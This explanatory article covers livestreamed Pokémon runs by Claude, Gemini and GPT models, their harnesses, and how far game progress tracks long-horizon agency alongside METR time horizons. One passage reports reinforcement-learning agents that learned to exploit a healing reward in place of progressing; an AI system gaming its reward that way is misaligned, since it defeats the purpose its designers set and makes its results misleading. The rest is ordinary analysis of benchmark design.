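# Claude Plays Pokémon and other livestreamed game runs as measures of AI agents' progress

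## How a language model plays Pokémon on a livestream

Claude Plays Pokémon is a Twitch livestreaming channel where Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, plays Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996. The channel opened on 25 February 2025. Claude takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot press a button by itself. A layer of software that developers call the harness, or scaffolding, shows it the game, gives it tools and a place to keep notes, and turns its answers into button presses.

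An independent developer soon started a similar stream for Google's Gemini models, and one for OpenAI's models followed later. Gemini finished its game in May 2025, and Claude finished its game in May 2026. Many viewers watched for the comedy, but people also cited progress in the game as a sign of long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of dependent decisions without losing track of it.

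### The game as a task

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are the same game, except that a few creatures appear in only one of them. The player walks a character around a map of square tiles, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight other trainers. The player starts in a house in Pallet Town and has to leave it, find Professor Oak, get a first Pokémon and travel through a series of towns, eight of which have a gym. Beating a gym's leader earns a badge, and people usually measure a run's progress in badges. With all eight, the player can cross Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles, and face the game's last five opponents, the Elite Four and the Champion. An average person needs about 26 hours to finish the game, according to the essay *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025).

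Language models handle Pokémon battles fairly well. Battles are turn-based, with a short menu of options and a system of strengths and weaknesses much like rock-paper-scissors. Navigation is harder. Viridian Forest and the cave of Mt. Moon are mazes, and many routes stay blocked until the player has the right item or ability. To get past a small tree blocking the road, for instance, the player must find the move Cut, teach it to a Pokémon that can learn it, stand in front of the tree and use the move from a menu.

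Progress in the game sometimes depends on talking to a character. For example, the way to Vermilion City opens only after the player helps a character named Bill, which takes three interactions in a fixed order. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* that leaving Bill's house partway through resets the sequence. They also note that after Mt. Moon the player can do many of the tasks in various orders, so choosing what to do next becomes part of the problem.

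The game waits for each button press, however long that takes. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the character returns to the last Pokémon Center visited, where the team is healed, and play continues. A player can do lasting damage by throwing away a useful item or overwriting a good move, but this rarely makes the game unwinnable. So a model that plays badly seldom loses outright, but it can keep repeating the same actions without progress until somebody resets the run. This happened in an early run when Claude didn't talk to Bill, a character the player must talk to in order to advance.

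### From side project to public stream

David Hershey, who built Claude Plays Pokémon, helps Anthropic's customers make agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a long task without a person steering each move. He started the project on the side around June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. He wanted to see how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time", as he put it in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025). He didn't program a route for Claude to follow, because that would have tested only whether it follows instructions, and he already knew that it did.

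Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the first house, according to a chart in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). Accounts of 3.5 Sonnet differ, probably because Anthropic released two models under that name. According to Summify, a site that publishes machine-made summaries of recordings, the first barely managed to choose a starting Pokémon, and the upgraded version of October 2024 reached Viridian City, the next town. Futurism's report that Claude 3.5 stalled in Pallet Town fits only the first version. Hershey posted updates to an internal Slack channel, where for a while it was news if Claude got out of the house and found Oak.

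Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, was a reasoning model, meaning it could work through a problem at length in text before answering. Anthropic's launch post credited it with three badges, earned in a run inside the company. The public stream began on 25 February, and when The Information checked it that week, Claude was still in Mt. Moon, which comes before the second badge. By then, following Hershey's tests had become a pastime at Anthropic, and the company opened the stream so that outsiders could follow along. The channel described itself as "a passion project", according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*. It also showcased a newly launched model, which matters when Anthropic's own chart is used as evidence.

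### One step of the original harness

A step, which many sources call an "action", is one turn of the model, from reading the game's state to choosing an input. In his 2025 talk *Claude plays Pokemon*, Hershey described the cycle as planning, acting, learning from the result and repeating. In his example, the model decides to talk to the character's mother, presses A, finds a dialogue box in the next image and concludes that it worked. The description below covers how the harness supported this cycle in the stream's first months. Hershey has changed the harness many times since.

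A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the harness sends it a fixed set of instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the model's own notes and the recent history of the run. Hershey described the design in Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast interview. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine summary of that interview, puts the total at up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn. Long experiments at that rate can cost thousands of dollars. All of this input has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once, which was 200,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

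The newest item in the package is a screenshot. The harness overlays a grid of coordinates and marks which tiles the character can walk on. It also reads game-state data directly from the game's memory and passes it on as text: the name of the area, the character's coordinates, money, badges, items, and the level, health and moves of each Pokémon. Hershey added this data because Claude often misread the screen.

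Next the model writes out its reasoning, usually in a paragraph that viewers could read beside the game. Engadget quoted one in which Claude meets a wild Zubat on its way to the tile (24,24) and decides to flee to save its strength. The model then makes a tool call, a request in a set format that the harness carries out. Claude had one tool for pressing buttons, another for editing its notes, and a third called the navigator. The navigator is ordinary code, with no language model, that takes a tile's coordinates, finds the shortest walkable path and presses the direction buttons. It reaches only tiles that are on the screen, as a commenter on the essay *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) stressed, so Claude still had to work out which way to go in a large maze. Hershey had seen the model move around badly but fight competently, so he instructed it to use the navigator for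 walking and to press buttons directly in battle.

The harness then returns a new screenshot and fresh game-state data, or an error message if the navigator found no path. BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* (2025) quotes the channel's claim that Claude "can see what's happening", but this is an overstatement because Claude receives only still images, after its inputs have run. In his talk, Hershey described how Claude would queue a long row of A presses to get through a conversation, intending to stop when the conversation ended. It couldn't stop, and the extra presses started the conversation again. In a worse case he described, Claude accidentally overwrote one of a Pokémon's moves. To address the problem, Hershey added a line to the instructions explaining that Claude cannot watch a sequence while it runs.

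Even a large context window fills up quickly at this rate. The harness kept 30 messages of history. Past that limit, it prompted Claude to summarise recent events, deleted the old messages and put the summary at the start of a new conversation. Only Claude's notes, which it saved outside the context window and could read again later, carried over unchanged. Hershey's harness stored them in a "knowledge base" capped at 8,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. Claude used the notes to record its location, its objectives, the state of its team and what it had learned about the map. Over a game lasting tens of thousands of steps, almost all the information it had about earlier play had to fit in the notes and the latest summary.

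Hershey added a second instance of Claude, known as Critic Claude, to check the notes after a summary. It looked for contradictions, stale entries and gaps, and sent its comments to the instance that was playing. Its instructions also aimed to help the player when it got stuck in common ways. The critic was the same model as the player, and it could presumably catch a note that contradicted another much more easily than a false note that was consistent with the rest.

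Claude can misread the screen even when it is only walking to a building. If its team is hurt and it wants to reach the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, the game-state data gives the city and the character's tile, but Claude has to judge from the picture which building is the Center and where its door is. On the early stream, Claude recorded in its notes that the character was directly in front of the Center's entrance, but the building was an ordinary house. It discovered the mistake a few steps later, when its attempts to go in did nothing. The same notes recorded that it had earlier mistaken the bike shop for the Center. The error at the house did little harm, but if the harness had cleared the history before Claude tried the door, the false note would have remained after the screenshot was gone, and Claude would have kept planning around a Pokémon Center that wasn't there.

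### The other streams

Joel Zhang, a software engineer known online as Joel Z, created Gemini Plays Pokémon after the Claude stream gave him the idea. He says he is unaffiliated with Google. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports talk among viewers that Google had emailed him and may have helped with credits or usage limits, but its author had seen no confirmation. His first run used Pokémon Blue and a harness he wrote himself. It had the same broad parts as Hershey's and some additions, including a minimap of explored areas that the harness builds and gives to the model. Later in 2025, another independent developer streamed OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, using a different harness. A vision-only run gives the model less help, providing screenshots of the game but no map, navigation aid or game-state data.

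### The crowd and the trained agents

All these channels take their name from Twitch Plays Pokémon, which an anonymous Australian programmer launched on 12 February 2014. Viewers typed button names into the chat, and a script fed them to Pokémon Red. The character walked in circles, opened menus needlessly and, one Sunday, permanently released a dozen of its own Pokémon. After the crowd got stuck in a maze, the programmer added a mode in which viewers voted on the next input. They finished the game on 1 March, after a little more than 16 days, with over 1.16 million people taking part. The programmer had picked Pokémon partly because even very poor play tends to make some progress in it, and anyone interpreting the AI runs has to allow for that. But many viewers knew the game, could see the screen clearly, and drew up plans and argued over them, so the crowd's play wasn't random. Their disadvantage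 compared with Claude was that they had to share the controls.

Reinforcement-learning agents are the other comparison, and a 2023 YouTube video of one helped inspire the Anthropic project. Such an agent starts with no knowledge of the game or of anything else. It plays repeatedly, and a training program adjusts it to favor actions that led to reward. Pleines and colleagues trained one on the opening part of Pokémon Red, about a fifth of the game. It earned 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a stage of a quest, and 0.005 for each new tile. It also earned points for healing and gaining levels.

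The agent's progress depended heavily on the details of those rewards. Without the reward for new tiles, the agent achieved none of the milestones. When that reward was ten times larger, it explored almost constantly and rarely beat the first gym leader. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur learned to exploit the healing reward and never reached Cerulean City. Agents also struggled with Bill's three interactions. In the version with faster text and no battle animations, 71% of runs entered his house, but only 19% finished his quest. An agent with a built-in memory finished it in 48% of runs.

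In February 2025, before the Claude stream opened, a small network trained by reinforcement learning finished the entire game, helped by rewards tailored to particular places. Hershey wanted to know how far a general model would get without training on the game. Claude knew some facts about Pokémon from its general training, such as the names and order of the gym leaders, but it had not been trained with rewards over thousands of attempts at areas like Mt. Moon.

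A step also means something different for the two kinds of player. For Pleines and colleagues' agents, it is one button press, and skilled humans needed about 11,000 presses to reach Cerulean City. One of Claude's steps can include a paragraph of reasoning and an entire walk across the screen.

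## The case that game progress shows long-horizon agency

Hershey returns to the game with each major Claude release, and he pays more attention to how the model behaves after many hours of play than to its badge count. He told Engadget that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was possible for the first time to "squint and see signs of life". Earlier models would make a wrong guess and act on it indefinitely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wasted hours on wrong guesses, but eventually it tried something else. A ten-minute test couldn't reveal this difference, because both kinds of model would spend the whole test acting on the wrong guess.

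The main reason to take the streams seriously as a measure is that some faults appear only when a model has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions, and a game of tens of thousands of steps is long enough for them to appear. Zhang values the game for a similar reason, which is that an agent doing long work must not forget what it has just done.

Anthropic used the game in two product launches. In February 2025, it said Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges because it tried several strategies and questioned its earlier assumptions. It predicted that the same ability to stay focused on an open-ended goal would help developers build agents. The same post included results on OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer with mouse and keyboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor had similar results at first, but the gap widened as the models took more steps. This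 strengthens the argument from the Pokémon chart, because the newer model's advantage also grew with the length of the work on a quite different task.

The evidence from the Claude 4 launch in May 2025 was less convincing. Anthropic illustrated Claude Opus 4's improved memory with a "Navigation Guide" that the model wrote for itself while playing, but published no new progress chart. Hershey told a reporter that Opus 4 had earned three badges, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

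Julian Bradshaw, who wrote *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, argued late in 2025 that Claude's stream was a purer test of a language model than rival streams. By then Gemini and GPT models had finished Pokémon games and Claude hadn't. Bradshaw's reason was that Claude's harness had stayed fairly simple and Hershey had let Claude struggle at the same obstacles for months without substantial help. If the harness barely changes, a new model probably gets further because it is a better model. The harness did change somewhat over the stream's fifteen months, so this comparison is most reliable for models released close together.

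### From three badges to the Champion

In Anthropic's chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 steps to earn its third badge. That is perhaps 140 hours of play at the public stream's pace. The second public run used the same model but had earned only two badges when it ended at about 35,000 steps.

Progress on the stream then seemed to stall for most of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran into two obstacles in the middle of the game: the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with arrow tiles that send the character sliding, and the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, which stands behind a tree the player has to cut down. The newer models did reach this point faster than the older ones, but a badge count doesn't measure speed.

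Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent about 68 hours there on its third run, or roughly 17,000 steps at that run's pace. But Opus 4.5 also got badly stuck, first at Erika's gym and then in two large buildings. It spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office tower occupied by criminals, after needing only 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. The Safari Zone, which viewers had worried about more, took 8,000. In the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open and close barriers, Opus 4.5 couldn't work out what each switch did and kept writing wrong conclusions into its notes, and it took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed. It went on to earn all eight badges, then got stuck in Victory Road, where its step count passed 230,000.

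Hershey restarted the game when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and the new model reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 had needed at least 199,000, counting only the stretches listed above, but it used 162,000 of those in Silph Co. and the mansion and only about 37,000 elsewhere. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from not getting stuck in those two buildings. Supporters of the measure would hope to see this from a model that had become better at recovering from its mistakes, but a lucky run could produce the same result, and there was only one run of each model to compare.

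Opus 4.6 then spent months in Victory Road without getting out. Opus 4.7, using a somewhat modified harness, got through it and beat the Champion in May 2026.

### What changed in the play

Long-term viewers of the stream describe changes that step counts don't measure, most clearly in how Claude uses its notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but seldom seemed to read them, and viewers used to guess whether it would read them this time and which part it would look at. It also showed little sign of using anything older than the last few messages, even though its context window held much more.

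Opus 4.5 could refer back to roughly the last 15 minutes of play, and it could usually follow a route again once it had written it down. In the Safari Zone it searched area by area and found the move Surf, but walked past the Gold Teeth, an item the player trades for Strength, the move needed to push the boulders in Victory Road. Much later it realised it had to go back, and it used its notes to get there quickly. Missing an item early in the game could have ended an older model's run.

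Because Opus 4.5 relied on its notes, one false entry could also hold it up for days. An observer compared the model to a person who can't form new memories and lives by written reminders, which helps explain why it could look competent for an afternoon and hopeless for a week.

The agents also got better at escaping loops, though more slowly. On its third run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly concluded that it could reach Cerulean City without crossing Mt. Moon, because the road is called Route 4 on both sides of the mountain. Whenever it wandered into the cave and began to make progress, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to get out and look for the nonexistent road again. It escaped this loop only after Critic Claude pointed it out.

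Opus 4.5 made a comparable mistake at Erika's gym. For about four days and 8,000 steps, it circled the building, trying to walk through walls and use Cut on the roof. Then it gave up without prompting and went to do the Team Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

By Opus 4.7, the readiness to leave an area had drawbacks as well as benefits. When the model had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get the move that lights up caves, which it didn't need because the harness already marked the walkable tiles. It also travelled back and forth between dungeons it could have finished one at a time. Viewers disagreed about whether it was more or less stubborn than Opus 4.6, and nobody had a count that could settle the question.

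The evidence of improvement is weakest for planning. Opus 4.5 pursued one immediate goal at a time and rarely did anything that would only help later. Opus 4.7 did better in at least one important case. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought healing items and revives before trying again, and it used a revive in the final battle. It had also worked out that trainers start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight, so it could avoid them. Opus 4.5 had treated those fights as more or less random.

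### The card key in Silph Co.

The search of Silph Co. shows how these abilities combine and how hard it is to infer any one of them from the result. Locked doors divide the tower's many floors, and the player needs a Card Key to open them. The key lies in an out-of-the-way part of the building and looks like any other item, a small ball on the floor. A player who doesn't know where it is has to search floor by floor, keep track of which rooms they have checked, and pick up any items they find.

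Opus 4.5 kept looking for the key for weeks, so in the plainest sense it didn't lose track of its goal. But it had come to treat items on the ground as worthless, and it assumed the key would not be one of them. It often missed such items even though the harness put a small text label on them. When it did notice the ball containing the key, it usually dismissed it as an unimportant character. Its notes also could not cover the whole building, so it returned to floors it had already searched and, under the same assumption, missed the key again. It eventually picked up the key on a trip much like the others, and viewers could see no reason why it did so then.

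Opus 4.5 got through Silph Co. more by persisting despite its own mistake than by solving it, a difference that the milestone alone doesn't show. Persistence is a real part of long-horizon agency, and most people with the same difficulties would have quit. But for about 50,000 steps, Opus 4.5 failed to notice that a belief was no longer useful, and noticing this is the part of agency that agents need most in ordinary work.

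Opus 4.7 had a different problem in the same building. It had the key but mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the key. After a while it left, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back. The mistake was as silly as the earlier one but delayed the model far less.

### "Worse than a 6-year-old"

In March 2025, Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had used the same stream to argue that language models were a long way from being capable agents. It said that Claude was playing "worse than a 6-year-old would", and that it reasoned well over short stretches, such as battles, but lacked executive function, the ability to hold several goals at once, rank them, and keep track of what has happened. For example, after a defeat sent it back to a Pokémon Center, Claude mistakenly concluded that it had already crossed Mt. Moon and deleted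 all its notes about the cave. Hershey had just given it a better memory system, which helped it navigate but didn't prevent this mistake. Bradshaw concluded that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would probably not arrive within two years without "some new paradigm".

Many replies were about the human players Claude was being compared with. One commenter had got stuck in the first room at the age of eight or nine, as Claude 3.0 Sonnet did. To leave, the player has to stand on a rug and press the down button. So many children missed this that a later remake made the rug stick out from the wall. Other people remembered mistaking the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall, or deleting their saved game because they thought fainting meant they had lost.

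Critics also disputed the figure of 26 hours for an average player. It comes from a website where players enter their own completion times, so it leaves out everyone who gave up, and probably many who were embarrassed at how long they took. Bradshaw granted some of this but thought keen players were a fair comparison, because Claude would keep trying to finish and had been trained on a lot of text about the game. Bradshaw also recalled finishing the game as a child in about 26 hours. One commenter wished for a stream of a six-year-old playing without help, which would have been better evidence than the anecdotes.

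These replies weaken the claim about six-year-olds more than the claim that Claude was playing badly. Children do get stuck in the first room, but none of the commenters described spending 68 hours in Mt. Moon. A more damaging reply came from the commenter who had been trapped in the first room, who wanted to consider memory, vision and executive function separately. On this view, Claude's executive function might already be as good as a person's, while its visual memory was worse than a small child's. If so, the stream was weak evidence about whether models can plan. The deleted notes are evidence against this view, though, because that mistake could happen without misreading an image.

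Commenters drew opposite conclusions from the stream. One called the poor play convincing evidence that language models were far from general intelligence. Another predicted that a model would finish Pokémon Red in less than three months, and that everyone who had been disappointed would have to change their minds again. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue within that time, with more help from its harness than Claude had, but Claude took fourteen months. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also too optimistic about Claude in 2025, but from February 2026 they mostly expected, correctly, that it would finish in May or June.

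Opus 4.7 finished the game with a limited context window and a dependence on notes, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had before it. The viewers who had followed the runs most closely, including Bradshaw, didn't consider it a great leap over Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and attributed the win to small improvements that had added up. This bears on Bradshaw's argument, because it means the game, at least, didn't require a new paradigm. Hershey had allowed for this in his interview with Engadget, saying that Claude might lack only "a small, tiny set of skills" and that the game would stop being an interesting benchmark once Claude had them. But we can't tell from a very slow completion of a children's game whether general intelligence needs a new paradigm.

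### METR's time horizons over the same months

If the game measures long-horizon agency, its results should roughly agree with other measures of it. The best known is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

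The table compares these horizons with the stream. The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from the older set of tasks in METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026), published before METR corrected its measurements that March. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Furthest point on Claude's stream | 50% time horizon |
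|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Middle of the game | 56 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No further | 75 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | No further | 86 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No further | 114 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No further | 122 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Victory Road, eight badges | 289 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, in far fewer steps | About 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished the game | No figure listed |

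Progress on the stream stalled in 2025 while the time horizon more than doubled, so anyone relying on the stream alone would have missed real progress. The individual estimates are rough, and the 95% intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (28 to 94 minutes) and Sonnet 4.5 (59 to 252 minutes) overlap. But METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the separate figures, and the ranking of all five models matches their order of release or comes close to it.

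From Opus 4.5 on, game progress and METR's time horizon rose together. Opus 4.5 had by far the longest horizon of any Claude model up to then, and it made the breakthrough in the game. Opus 4.6 improved greatly on both measures, although Cotra warns against taking its 12-hour horizon literally, because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test it.

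Part of the disagreement in 2025 comes from how each measure is built. METR averages over more than a hundred separate tasks, so a model that gets a little better at many things gets a better score. The game's tasks must be done in order. A model that can't find the tree in front of Erika's gym gets no credit for being able to do what comes later. Once it solves that problem, it may advance a long way at once, past obstacles it could perhaps have handled months earlier. The number of steps taken to reach a fixed point would have been a more sensitive measure, and by that measure the models of 2025 did improve.

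The kind of work also matters, and the stream is much closer to visual computer tasks than to software. When METR applied its method to tasks that depend on looking at a screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, partly because the models perceived so poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would manage visual tasks of one to three minutes.

Pokémon Red's length as a task in METR's sense is harder to judge. METR's model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split up among many people. Searching Silph Co. resembles debugging, but much of the game doesn't, because the saved game preserves the badges, items and team, and a player who arrives at the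 next town needs to remember little about the last one. The game also allows unlimited attempts, whereas METR stops its runs at a limit on time and text. A model can therefore finish a 26-hour game without having a horizon close to 26 hours.

Both measures have since become less useful for tracking progress in new models. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. By then Claude had finished Pokémon Red, so later models could not get further in that game.

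## The objection that the runs measure the harness

In April 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, posted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned its fifth badge in Pokémon Blue. He added that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes the post. Gemini finished the game in May, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*.

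Kilpatrick's caveat is also the main objection to using the runs to compare models. By 19 April, Gemini had gone nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many steps (68,000 versus 215,000), according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. But when asked on Reddit why Gemini was doing so much better, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." On his page about the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asked viewers not to consider the stream a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information.

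### What Gemini's harness supplied

Zhang's harness, like Claude's, provided a screenshot with a grid over it and game-state data. It also labelled individual tiles in text before the model began to reason, including doorways, ladders and parts of puzzles. Models of early 2025 read the Game Boy screen badly, so each label gave Gemini information it might have missed in the image. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's technical report, notes that Gemini played about as well without the images as with them, which means the text contained nearly everything it was using.

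The harness also built a minimap as the character explored and gave it to Gemini as text. Zhang didn't consider the minimap cheating, because people build a mental map as they play and models couldn't yet do so on their own.

For difficult routes, Gemini could call the Pathfinder, a second instance of Gemini instructed to plan a path by reasoning alone. It usually imitated breadth-first search, which checks every tile one move away, then every tile two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target. Bradshaw thought Claude's navigator was arguably the better tool, since it reliably reached any valid tile on the screen. A commenter disagreed, because the Pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map if Gemini had already explored the way. Gemini could then cross a familiar maze in a turn or two, so it was less likely to lose track of its goal. The commenter probably had the better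 argument, since Claude's longest delays came in mazes and buildings much larger than the screen.

Another instance, the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, worked out the order in which to push the boulders in Victory Road. Zhang said Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles without the strategist, but less reliably. The main instance decided when to call either specialist, and *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, in The Decoder, took this as a sign that the main instance could at least tell routine situations from complex ones.

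The table compares the two harnesses as they were in the spring of 2025.

| Part | Gemini's harness | Claude's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with grid and detailed text labels | Screenshot with grid and walkable tiles marked |
| Areas off the screen | Text minimap of explored areas | No map |
| Finding a route | Second Gemini instance, across any explored area | Ordinary code, only to tiles on the screen |
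| Boulder puzzles | Another Gemini instance | No special help |
| Memory | Summary about every 100 steps, plus saved goals | Summary after 30 messages, plus notes |
| Critic | Every 25 steps, with advice on what to do next | After each summary |

Gemini's two specialists helped at places where Claude later got stuck. The Pathfinder got Gemini through the Team Rocket Hideout, one of the two obstacles that held up Claude models for most of 2025. The Boulder Puzzle Strategist helped in Victory Road, which neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 got out of. Both models also had trouble recognising the floor switches that the boulders have to cover, while Gemini's harness labelled puzzle parts like these.

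### Changes during the first run

Zhang wrote much of the harness during the first run. He added the Pathfinder on 14 April, while Gemini was stuck in the hideout's maze of arrow tiles, and Gemini then solved the maze. He also told Gemini directly to stay on that floor and finish the maze, but it left anyway.

He maintained that his interventions improved Gemini's reasoning in general and never gave it specific hints, with one exception. He had told Gemini to talk to a Team Rocket member twice to get the Lift Key, because of a bug that the game's makers fixed in a later version. The instruction to stay in the maze looks like a second exception, though it didn't help. A more typical change was a line in the prompt discouraging Gemini from planning routes across several floors, since it tended to invent parts of them.

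Zhang pointed out that Hershey had refined Claude's harness in the same way before the public stream began, whereas Gemini's viewers saw the whole process. This is a fair answer to the charge of cheating. But long-horizon agency includes noticing that an approach has failed and finding another, and a developer who adds a maze tool after watching a model fail at a maze has done both for the model.

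### Two runs of Pokémon Blue

Zhang therefore started a second run with the finished harness. He wiped Gemini's memory and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system made progress impossible, in which case he would fix the problem and start again. He restarted this run on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside Claude Opus 4.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, gives 813 hours for the first completed run and 406.5 for the second. The number of steps fell from about 106,500 to 36,801. The first step count is approximate, partly because the stream's counter wasn't running for roughly the first 48 hours.

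Gemini's second run took half as many hours as its first and 65% fewer steps. The reductions differ because an average step took about 27 seconds in the first run and 40 in the second. Counting only steps would overstate how much faster Gemini had become.

The second run answers the complaint about interventions, but it can't show how much Gemini itself had improved, because it used both a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the finished harness. Zhang had developed that harness while watching a model play the same game, so it already contained tools for the obstacles ahead. Even with those tools, Gemini didn't play well. It needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and Champion, and after some of the defeats it spent hours solving Victory Road again when it could have flown past it.

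*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps using another harness, which gave it screenshots, tile colours and other game-state data, and let it keep a list of goals and build its own minimap. The grid below shows four of the 2025 runs by model and harness, with a dash for each pairing that has no known run.

| Model | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness, during changes | Gemini's harness, finished | GPT's harness |
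|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges in Red | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, early version | — | Finished Blue, about 106,500 steps | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | — | — | Finished Blue, 36,801 steps | — |
| GPT-5 | — | — | — | Finished Red, 6,470 steps |

No two of these runs share a model or a harness, so any difference between them could come from either. One more run, using the early version of Gemini with the finished harness, would have given a rough idea of how much the harness contributed to the improvement.

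Later runs don't fill these gaps. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a sequel, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about a quarter of each total for Gemini's second run, but the model, harness and game were all different. Zhang came closer to a controlled comparison by racing two Gemini models on stream, which he described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*.

### Steps and button presses

Karten and colleagues note that the projects variously count "steps", "actions" and "turns" and have no shared definition of any of them. If one harness lets a model send ten button presses at once and another allows two, the same route can produce very different totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total of 36,801 is nearly six times GPT-5's 6,470, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5 played nearly six times as efficiently. Hours have a different problem, because the streams freeze the game while the model thinks,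 so a slow model takes longer but never risks missing a turn.

The same difficulty arises within Claude's stream. For Opus 4.7, Hershey allowed longer sequences of button presses in one step, including repeated presses of A in menus and conversations. To run from a wild Pokémon, for example, a player has to dismiss a message, choose the option to run, and dismiss another message. A model that must stop after each press takes several steps to do this, while one that can queue the presses may need only one step for the same actions. Fewer steps also leave more of the context window for the boulder puzzles, so the change may have improved the model's play as well as lowering its step count.

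One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 would need more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. No simple conversion can settle this, because earlier models might have used the longer sequences badly, as the first ones did when they queued too many presses of A. Opus 4.7 clearly got further than Opus 4.6, since it won the game, but its step count is poor evidence that it progressed faster.

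Over the life of the stream, Hershey also removed Critic Claude, some visual hints, much of the general advice in the prompt, and limits on the notes that had helped prevent mistakes. For Opus 4.7, he added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots to consult later. The zoom tool probably didn't determine the run's outcome, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without it. Opus 4.6 might have done better or worse with the new harness, but nobody has reported trying it.

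### Different models on one harness

The obvious remedy is to give several models the same harness. A friend of Bradshaw's tried this in April 2025 and described the results in *Research Notes*. The friend added map labels, coloured overlays for walkable and blocked tiles, and a critic to a basic harness that Hershey had released. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all played with largely the same version.

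No model clearly won. Gemini's vision was somewhat better than Claude's, but Claude was quicker to correct its earlier mistakes. In the first room, o3 once went straight to the stairs, which neither of the others did, but it then lost hundreds of steps because it misplaced the first Pokémon by two tiles and kept acting on the error. The friend wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude on a shared harness, even though Gemini's stream was far ahead at the time. This supports Zhang's view that his harness accounted for most of the difference. But the tests were informal and covered only the early game, and the friend kept changing the harness between them. Longer runs would soon have become expensive, at about $30 for 2,000 steps.

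The friend also found it hard to make a harness that didn't favour one model over another. O3 often ignored information returned by a tool call, so the friend put it in a separate message. Gemini needed its text in one block before the picture. Using the same format for all three models would have favoured whichever one it suited.

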